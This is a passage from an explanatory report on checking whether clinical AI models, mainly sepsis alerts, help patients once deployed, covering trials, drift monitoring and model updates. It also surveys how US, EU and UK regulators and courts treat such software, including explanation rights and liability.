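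The positive predictive value is still correct, because it covers only flagged patients and all of them had the test. A hospital that tracks only this value may therefore not notice the problem. The missing diagnoses would also distort conformal prediction if the hospital drew its reference patients from these records, because some of the people counted as healthy would be ill.

The remedy is to test some patients whom the model did not flag. If the hospital tests a random tenth of them, about 943 people, it should find about 2 of the 20 missed cases. Multiplying by ten gives the right answer on average, but such a small count can vary a lot by chance. Finding none would suggest a sensitivity of 100%, and finding four would suggest 67%. The hospital can get a steadier estimate by testing a larger share of patients just below the threshold, where missed cases should be more common, and weighting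 the results so that a patient with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten people and a patient with a one in two chance counts as two. If diagnosis requires a biopsy, which doctors can't justify for someone at low risk, the hospital would have to follow a sample of unflagged patients and count those later diagnosed with the disease.

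## How is a model verified once it is in use?

A hospital can estimate how many cases its model misses by checking a sample of unflagged patients, but this does not show whether any patient is better off because of the model. A patient benefits only if the alert comes before staff would have acted anyway, someone responds to it, and the response helps. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a tool that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. The receiving departments had limited capacity, so the predictions did not change the routines that determine when patients leave the emergency department. After working with the tool, staff were less likely to agree that a real-time dashboard could support their daily work.

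A model that predicts poorly can also be part of a system that helps patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) mentions a small randomised trial at one centre in which patients did better with the first Epic Sepsis Model. In Michigan, that model's early alerts were no better than guessing. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, patients in the trial's model group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. But the software also notified a pharmacist, which may have mattered as much as the score.

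### What a trial adds

If researchers randomise who gets the alert, the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Randomising individual patients has a drawback here, because one nurse may look after patients with and without the alert and start looking for sepsis in all of them. Researchers can randomise whole wards instead. In a stepped rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alert, and groups of wards switch it on in random order:

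| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward group A | Off | On | On | On |
| Ward group B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Ward group C | Off | Off | Off | On |

From month 3 to month 6, some wards have the alert and others do not, so the hospital can compare them over the same months, when a wave of influenza would affect both. A hospital that switched on the alert everywhere at once could compare its results only with earlier ones. Managers may also accept a staggered rollout more readily, since every ward eventually gets the alert. However, patients with the alert come, on average, from later months, so the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from other changes over time.

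Few studies measure what happens when hospitals use a model's alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis models, and only three of them measured this. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60% without it. Faster antibiotics should help, but these figures don't show whether more patients survived.

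### TREWS and COMPOSER

TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals in a study published in 2022. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert identified before they received antibiotics. These patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

The study was not randomised, and it compared responses to an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without one. Clinicians may confirm an alert more readily when the case is clear or the ward is quiet, and patients in those circumstances might do better anyway. An alert also can't help if staff ignore it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped to design it. In 2023, by contrast, staff at one major health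 system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts.

COMPOSER, the sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate", went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's hourly score crossed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert listing the main factors behind the score. The nurse could answer that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would tell a doctor immediately. Nurses said they would tell a doctor for more than half of the alerts, and left about 6% unanswered. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month.

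Boussina and colleagues compared the 145 days after the alert's launch with the 705 days before it. Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A statistical model that adjusted for season, trends and severity of illness predicted that mortality after the launch would have been 11.4% without the alert. The reported reduction is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. More than half of this reduction is the difference between the forecast and the earlier average of 10.3%, so the result depends heavily on the forecast being right. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

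The alert could also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The number of sepsis patients rose by about a tenth, from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day afterwards. If the extra patients were only mildly ill and would have survived anyway, mortality would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% without the alert saving anyone. However, organ-failure scores and lactate levels suggest that patients were about equally ill in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The extra cases might instead be due to winter.

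Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months and did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Their study also can't show whether the reasons in the alert made any difference, since every alert included them.

### A randomised rollout in Saudi Arabia

The largest of these randomised tests used a much simpler alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports the SCREEN trial, which randomised 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals to nine start dates. Software checked the record for three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) and raised an alert if two appeared within 12 hours. Anyone can read this rule, so the trial tests whether alerts from records can help patients, but not whether a complex model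 would do better.

Critical Care Reviews, which appraises trials in intensive care, reports the results for 60,055 admissions. In-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjustment for time period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The two results can both be right. The rollout ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so more of the patients with alerts were admitted during the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients with alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. Equal mortality in sicker patients would be an improvement, but the benefit then appears only after statistical adjustment, and adjusting for a pandemic is difficult. The changes in care also seem modest for such a large effect. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous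 fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not.

After adjustment, the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher with the alert, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotics, were 30% higher. Emergency resuscitation calls also rose, but new detections of multidrug-resistant bacteria fell. A hospital that counted only how many septic patients got prompt treatment would have missed these changes.

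### Trials and evaluations since then

Two further evaluations from 2026 had favourable results. Nahass and colleagues studied automatic calls to a hospital's rapid response team, triggered by a machine-learning score. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports fewer deaths and more calls. This is an association, so other changes in care may have contributed. Taylor and colleagues evaluated an AI tool for sorting emergency patients by urgency. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports that nurses who used the tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster.

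Higher compliance with a quality measure does not always mean better outcomes for patients. In a randomised trial of AI that reviewed sepsis records and gave doctors feedback, compliance with a US quality measure was 82.9% with the AI and 70.1% under the standard protocol. Clinical Trials Arena reports that intensive-care admissions and 30-day mortality did not differ significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, too few to rule out a modest effect on deaths. SCREEN's planners calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall of less than one percentage point.

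An AI alert can reduce deaths when it finds a danger that doctors can treat. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial that used heart tracings, not health records, 0.2% of high-risk patients died of heart disease with the alert and 2.4% without it. The estimate is imprecise, and the reduction could be anywhere from 44% to 99%. Similar evidence for health records may come from a stepped rollout of cardiac arrest predictions in Korean hospitals, whose protocol Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published in October as *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. No such trial of Curiosity or Delphi-2M appears to exist.

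### A language model in the emergency department

SHAKED, which combines several language models, has been in use at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa since early 2026. It reads structured data from each emergency patient's record and suggests diagnoses and treatments. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a stage 1 evaluation under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support. Such studies mainly examine whether a system works safely in real conditions and how clinicians use it. Researchers need this information before they can design a trial of patient outcomes.

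The hospital's trial registration, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*, lists three things to assess: the system's diagnostic reasoning, its effect on physicians' accuracy and its perceived usefulness. SHAKED's developers say it has cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes (Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026)). A quicker admission is not evidence that the diagnosis was right, even if SHAKED caused the whole improvement.

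### How accuracy decays

A model that helped patients in a trial may stop helping them as conditions change. Developers call this drift. Patients can change, as they did during SCREEN. The way data are coded can also change. If a laboratory switches its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a normal value goes from about 1 to about 88, and a model that hasn't been adjusted for the switch will interpret it as severe kidney failure. Medical practice changes too. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in every emergency patient, an order for the test no longer indicates that a doctor is worried, and a model that relied on this signal will raise more false alarms.

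COMPOSER's developers track the median of every input on a dashboard and compare it with limits from the training data. This should catch the creatinine problem quickly, but it could miss a better treatment that lowers the risk of death among patients whose measurements look the same as before. The team therefore also calculates sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks.

Chance limits what such checks can detect. The two San Diego departments had about 111 sepsis patients every two weeks, and the developers set the threshold for a sensitivity of 80%. The standard error is

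√(0.8 × 0.2 / 111) = 0.038

so sensitivity would normally vary between about 72% and 88% even if nothing had changed. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each one has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in 26 checks a year is 1 − 0.95^26, or 74%.

Long-range predictions are even harder to monitor. If Epic releases Curiosity in March 2027 as planned, hospitals can't fully check its first live two-year predictions until March 2029. Epic may well have replaced that version by then.

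### When success looks like failure

Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and misses 50 others who deteriorate. Staff treat all 200, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 100 from deteriorating.

| | Without extra treatment | With extra treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 50 | 50 |
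| Positive predictive value | 50% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 55% |

The 40 patients look like false alarms in the records, although the model is there to identify patients like them. As treatment improves, the model therefore appears to perform worse.

Retraining on these records could harm patients. The new model would estimate a 30% risk for patients of this kind. If the alert threshold is 40%, the software would stop flagging them, staff would stop giving the extra treatment, and half of these patients would again deteriorate. The pneumonia models underestimated the danger of asthma for the same reason.

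Alerts can also make measured accuracy too high, because a sepsis alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case. The problem is smallest when the outcome is already present at the time of the alert and a test can confirm it, as when a biopsy confirms a pancreatic tumour before treatment.

### Recovering the missing evidence

One remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens to those patients under ordinary care. In the example, withholding 100 alerts would give the positive predictive value to within about 10 percentage points. Withholding them would not harm patients if the alerts had no effect, but 50 of the 100 patients would deteriorate, and the alerts could have saved 20 of them.

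Withholding alerts is defensible because nobody knows beforehand which of these is true, as in any randomised trial. Once good trials have shown that an alert saves lives, withholding it would be hard to justify. A hospital could instead withhold alerts only from patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, or compare two versions of the alert in a randomised trial.

SCREEN is a large-scale example of this. The software ran silently on wards that had not yet switched on the alert, and it recorded 5,394 patients who would have triggered one. Even with the alert withheld, 72% of these patients received new antibiotics during their ward stay. The separation between wards with and without the alert was imperfect, as staff acknowledged alerts for about 12% of the patients, probably because some moved between wards.

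A hospital can also estimate the alert's effect by comparing patients just above the threshold, who get the alert, with those just below it, who don't. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, and the hospital doesn't have to withhold the alert from anyone who would normally get it. However, this measures the effect only near the threshold, and the sickest patients are far above it.

The third approach is to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. If treatment prevents a share e of deteriorations, then

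deteriorations without treatment = observed deteriorations / (1 − e)

With 60 observed deteriorations and e = 0.4, the formula gives 100, the correct number. If the hospital assumes that e is 0.2, it gets 75, and if it assumes 0.5, it gets 120, so the estimated positive predictive value ranges from 38% to 60%. The calculation poses no risk to current patients, but it may to future ones, because a hospital that overestimates the effect of its treatment can attribute a real decline in the model's performance to the treatment. The estimate of e should come from a trial where possible, and even then it may be imprecise. The upper limit of the confidence interval for COMPOSER's effect on mortality is more than ten times the lower limit.

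### Who does the monitoring

Each hospital is mostly responsible for verifying the models it uses. At the time of the 2021 Michigan study, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's sepsis tool, but no formal system monitored its performance across sites, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Few small hospitals could match San Diego, which had engineers, informatics researchers and doctors to monitor COMPOSER and began planning two to three years before launch.

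Software can do part of the verification. Epic's AI Trust and Assurance Suite, released in May 2024, automatically collects a hospital's data, maps them to a common format and calculates measures of a model's performance in near real time (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic releases AI validation suite*). Hospitals therefore don't need their own data scientists for the mapping. Staff can filter the results by demographic group to see whether the model performs worse for some patients (Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024)). Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's health system planned to study the suite by testing and monitoring AI tools locally.

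Epic publishes a validation tool as open-source software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Outsiders can therefore inspect how the tool calculates its results, which is important because Epic sells many of the models that hospitals would monitor. But any dashboard that compares predictions with recorded outcomes will count a patient as a false alarm when treatment prevented the predicted outcome, unless someone corrects for this.

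Outside help with verifying models has been slower to arrive. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reported that the Coalition for Health AI, a group of more than 3,000 health systems, companies and patient advocates, was setting up "assurance labs" to validate models and evaluate them in use. Two years later, UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) described significant gaps in validation, testing environments and measures of success. Its survey covered little more than two dozen health system leaders, too few to show what share of hospitals test their models for accuracy or bias.

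Hospitals that share a model could detect problems sooner by pooling their results. With one hospital's 111 cases, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Across 50 hospitals of that size, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, and the fall would be obvious within two weeks. Each hospital would still need its own figures, because the pooled average could be good even if the model fails at one hospital.

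### When to retrain or withdraw a model

COMPOSER's team decided before launch how far performance could fall before they retrained the model, and had not needed to do so by the time they published. Setting limits in advance is sensible because, once staff depend on a tool, it is tempting to excuse each small decline. But a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself call for retraining. The right response depends on the cause:

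| What the hospital finds | Likely cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| An input changes abruptly | New units or codes, or a broken data feed | Suspend the alert until staff have fixed the data |
| Risks are all too high or too low, but the ranking is still good | The outcome has become more or less common, or treatment has changed | Check for an effect of the alert itself, then recalibrate |
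| The ranking is worse even among patients whose alerts stayed hidden | The link between inputs and outcome has changed | Retrain, then repeat the silent trial |
| Accuracy is good, but staff do nothing differently | Alerts come too late or too often | Change who gets them and when, or withdraw the model |
| Harm from extra treatment exceeds the benefit | Too many false alarms, or a risky response | Withdraw the model |

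Retraining a model requires data collected before its alert went live, data from patients whose alerts were kept hidden, or data corrected for the effects of treatment. Withdrawing a model also takes preparation, because nurses who have relied on its alert for years may check patients less often themselves. A hospital should decide in advance who will take over those checks if the software stops running overnight.

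### When the vendor updates a shared model

Updating a model can invalidate a hospital's own tests of it. The second version of Curiosity codes records differently from the first, so it can estimate a different risk for the same patient. A threshold that a hospital chose for the old version might flag too many patients or too few. If every hospital gets the update on the same day, any new fault reaches all of them, and none still runs the old version for comparison.

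Hospitals can reduce the risk by running the new version silently beside the old one. Suppose that, of 10,000 patients, the old version flags 575, the new one flags 560, and both flag 480. To judge which version picks patients better, clinicians can start with the 95 patients flagged only by the old version and the 80 flagged only by the new one, instead of reading all 655 charts.

When a hospital tests an updated model by running it silently alongside the old version, reviewers should check the charts for signs of illness before each alert and not simply count later deteriorations. Counting deteriorations favours the update even if the two versions are equally good. Staff treat the patients whom the old version flags, which can prevent the deterioration it predicted and make a correct warning look false. Nobody sees the new version's alerts, so the patients whom it alone flags will deteriorate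 more often, making it look more accurate.

Vendors could make updates much safer by keeping the old version available, storing the version number with every prediction, and releasing each update to hospitals in random order. The random order would turn an ordinary release into a stepped-wedge trial. Epic could do this with Curiosity's first release by randomly choosing which of the organisations ready in March 2027 switch it on first, one use at a time.

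## What do regulators and courts require?

No law requires Epic to release Curiosity in random order, but developers and hospitals have other legal duties. Some rules require an explanation of the model's output, though these are the rarest. Others require information about the model itself, and a third group requires evidence that the model works, usually for a regulator or an independent assessor to examine.

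### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software for diagnosing or treating disease counts as a device unless Congress has exempted it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

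1. The software does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

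Software that fails any one of these four conditions is a device. Before selling it, the developer usually has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, or that it is equivalent to a device already on the market. An opaque model is therefore legal in the United States if the developer has this evidence. The FDA does not review evidence for software that meets all four conditions. The fourth condition in effect replaces the regulator's review with the clinician's, although experiments give little reason to think that clinicians reliably catch a model's mistakes.

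The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it describes where the agency intends to enforce the law. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function, which would have covered most of Curiosity's output. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 without any change in the statute. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the new version more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

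On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth condition, because a clinician with minutes to act has too little time to review the recommendation.

### Would Curiosity be exempt?

The guidance does not discuss Curiosity, but several of its examples are close to what such a model produces.

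| Software in the FDA's example | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement, if it meets the other conditions |
| The same, but for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | No enforcement, if it meets the other conditions |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
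| Predicts heart failure hospitalisation from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Device |

A two-year heart failure risk shown during an office visit resembles the first example. A sepsis alert like Epic's or COMPOSER is a device under this reading, regardless of how well its output is explained.

Curiosity's first version probably meets the first condition in a family doctor's office, since it receives codes and laboratory results but no images. The FDA accepts single test results as medical information but treats some repeated measurements as a pattern. One of its examples of a device is software that analyses a series of troponin readings over 24 hours. Hospital patients' records contain many such series. Apollo would fail this condition because it takes in medical images.

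The second condition is harder to apply. The FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks or guidelines, to support the relevance of the inputs to patient care. Smoking clearly qualifies, but the department a patient visited, or the gap between two visits, may help to predict a disease although no textbook lists it as a risk factor. The FDA would treat the cardiovascular software in the first example as a device if it also used genetic variants whose relevance is not established. The agency has not said whether the same reasoning applies to administrative entries in a record, a question that is bound to arise for a model that uses thousands of different tokens.

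The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. They should also report the results of clinical studies and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients. The output should alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data about the patient. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA lists AI among the methods a developer might describe, so it does not exclude black boxes on principle.

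Black-box software could be regulated as a device, as in the case of a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and states clearly who should use it and for which patients, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still classes it as a device for three reasons taken together: clinicians cannot tell which inputs it considers, they lack details of the development and validation data, and they aren't told which key variables influenced a recommendation.

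Epic could deal with the first two problems by publishing better documentation. The third calls for some explanation of the individual output, most obviously a list of attributions. But the FDA's guidance sets no test of whether such a list is faithful to the model, so a developer could display one that fits the guidance's wording and still misdescribes how the model reached its result. Developers may also propose other ways to meet the condition. Epic might argue that readable timelines are enough, although a timeline does not show which entries in the patient's history produced it.

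Software that reports a long-range risk with good documentation and a list of contributing factors has a reasonable chance of exemption from regulation as a device, but it would probably count as a device if it reported the number alone. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must provide information about the model and, at least in the FDA's view, some explanation of the output, but does not have to prove the software's performance to the agency.

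### Model cards for predictive tools

A second federal rule, HTI-1, applies whether or not the software is a device. ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, published it in January 2024. The rule covers record systems certified under the office's programme. These systems are used by more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

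Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers who supply a predictive tool as part of certified software must provide detailed "source attributes", often called a model card. These attributes include the tool's intended use, its training data, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how it performed in tests. Epic's record software is certified, so this requirement would cover Curiosity if Epic supplies the model as part of that software.

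HTI-1 requires developers to provide information about the model, but it doesn't require them to explain individual outputs or achieve good results. A developer whose tool has never been externally validated can comply by stating that no information on external validation is available. That statement is still useful to a hospital because it shows that the hospital has to validate the tool on its own.

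The office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed to end these duties. Its proposal, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It was published on 29 December 2025 and was open for comment until 27 February 2026, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as its reasons.

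Model cards are more useful to the staff who decide whether to buy a model, and which patients to test it on, than to doctors, who are unlikely to read about training data with a patient in the room. This weakens the first reason, because the cards could help these staff even if they don't help clinicians.

In August 2026 the office's website still presented HTI-5 as a proposed rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove anything until the rule is final. The model card duties would end on the day the office publishes a final rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). If that happens before March 2027, Epic could release Curiosity without a model card. The FDA's fourth condition would then be the main federal incentive to tell clinicians how the model performed in tests, but it matters only to developers that want the exemption.

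### What the EU's AI Act asks of medical software

The EU's AI Act does not require every medical AI to show its reasoning, though people often claim it does. The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, most of those duties are not yet in force, and none of them requires every system to explain each output.

Most current requirements come from the older Medical Device Regulation. It generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a device that an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine before sale. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence of the software's performance. The AI Act builds on this regulation by classifying AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require outside assessment. A model like Curiosity would fall into this category if Epic sold it in Europe for clinical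 use.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording. Under Article 13, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

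A manufacturer whose model cannot produce explanations of its outputs could therefore comply in other ways. A clinician might be able to interpret a 12.5% risk of COPD if the instructions show how often patients with that estimate develop the disease and which patients the developer tested the model on. But the general duty in Article 13 still applies, so a notified body could find the instructions inadequate if nobody could safely use a particular output without knowing the reasons for it.

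Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools "available", so a developer is not obliged to invent an explanation method that works. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Together, the three articles mostly require information about the model and proof of performance.

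Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only for certain systems listed in Annex III. The health uses on that list are emergency patient triage, decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. Medical devices are high-risk because of the device rules, not because they are on the list. A patient whose doctor used a model to help diagnose her cancer therefore normally has no right to an explanation under Article 86. A patient to whom triage software gave a low priority might have one, if the decision significantly affected him in a way he considers harmful.

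Even he could demand only an account of the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The hospital might answer that the software proposed a low priority, a nurse confirmed it, and his pulse and blood pressure were normal. It might not have to explain why the software proposed that priority.

### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Articles 13 to 15 therefore do not yet bind medical device manufacturers as of December 2026.

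The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes systems on the list high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Today, a patient could argue that Article 86 already applies, and the hospital could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

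The duties could also be narrower by 2028. Manufacturers can already use one set of documents for both the AI Act and the device rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because the product rules offer equal or better protection. Those limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

### A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

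The strongest demand for an explanation in EU law comes from data protection law, as applied in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about the assessment, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was very good.

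In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, available on BAILII) that the claimant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company cannot meet this requirement just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

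The ruling suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) also notes. Delphi-2M could supply this kind of counterfactual explanation more easily than Curiosity, because Curiosity's estimates vary by chance.

A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

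The words "actually applied" also seem to require something close to faithfulness from post hoc explanations, which the FDA's guidance does not mention. A chatbot's guess at the reasons for another model's estimate would presumably not qualify. But the court did not rule on attribution methods and has not said how accurate an approximation must be.

The ruling has limited reach in medicine because it covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor considers a predicted risk, examines the patient and then decides, the decision is not solely automated. For solely automated decisions, the GDPR generally forbids using health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

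But a decision can count as automated even when a human is involved. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the same court held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A court could well apply the same reasoning if software proposed removing 500 people from a waiting list for scans because their predicted risk was low, and a doctor approved all 500 within an hour without opening a chart. No court appears to have done so for a medical model.

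Patients also have a simpler right to obtain the personal data that a hospital holds about them and have errors corrected, whether or not any decision was automated. Someone whose record wrongly lists diabetes can have the entry removed without learning how much it raised the predicted risk. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case reported that these changes were still under negotiation after the AI amendments had passed.

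### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 to software with a medical purpose. These regulations derive from older EU rules, which let manufacturers place much decision-support software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The UK regulations require evidence of safety and performance, but for that class no independent assessor has to check it first. NHS standards also require both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys health software to document its clinical risks. None of these rules requires an explanation of each output.

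The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 governs significant decisions that software takes without meaningful human involvement. People must receive information about such a decision and be able to contest it, give their views and obtain human intervention. The restrictions are tighter when the decision uses health data. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but are not bound by it, because the EU court decided it after the UK left the EU.

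### When a clinician follows a wrong conclusion

Regulators decide what developers may sell, and courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Courts have ruled on few cases about clinical software, and apparently none about a clinician who relied on a prediction that nobody could examine, so they will have to apply older rules.

Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has lost weight. Curiosity estimates that his risk of pancreatic cancer is low, the doctor orders no scan, and a year later another doctor finds a tumour. If he sues for negligence, an English court would start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject such an opinion if it does not withstand logical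 analysis. The details vary among US states, but the standard is generally what a reasonably competent doctor would have done.

Under either approach, a low number from the model is a poor defence if the man's symptoms called for a scan. He would have to show that a competent doctor would not have relied on the model and that an earlier scan would have helped him, but he would not have to show why the model was wrong. The doctor could defend relying on it more easily if good studies covered patients like him and the profession had accepted the model for this purpose. Negligence law does not formally require an explanation of the output, and in such a case evidence that the model performs well would probably help the doctor more.

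Some legislatures have begun to regulate how clinicians use AI. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The law does not require an explanation of the AI's reasons.

### When a clinician overrides a correct one

A doctor might dismiss a high-risk flag that turns out to be right. The hospital's system may have stored the flag and when the doctor closed it, and that record could count against the doctor in court.

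In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple pressure test to a patient in her early thirties who turned out to have glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, among whom the disease affected about 1 in 25,000. The court thought the test was so inexpensive and harmless that the doctors should have done it anyway. Few other courts have followed the decision, but a patient's lawyer could make the same argument about a blood test that a doctor declined to order after an AI warning.

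A court should not treat every override that ends badly as negligent. If 14% of flagged patients have the disease, most patients whose flags a doctor dismisses will not have it. The court should ask whether a 14% risk justified a further test, given the test's own risks and everything else the doctor knew. A doctor who cannot explain the model can at least record the reasons for overriding it, such as a recent normal scan that the software had not received.

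### Hospitals and developers

Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and sometimes for their own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student broke his leg and lost it after doctors fitted the cast badly. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, which had not ensured adequate nursing and review of his treatment. By analogy, a hospital might be liable if it started using a model without testing it locally, or kept an alert running after its own monitoring had shown a fault.

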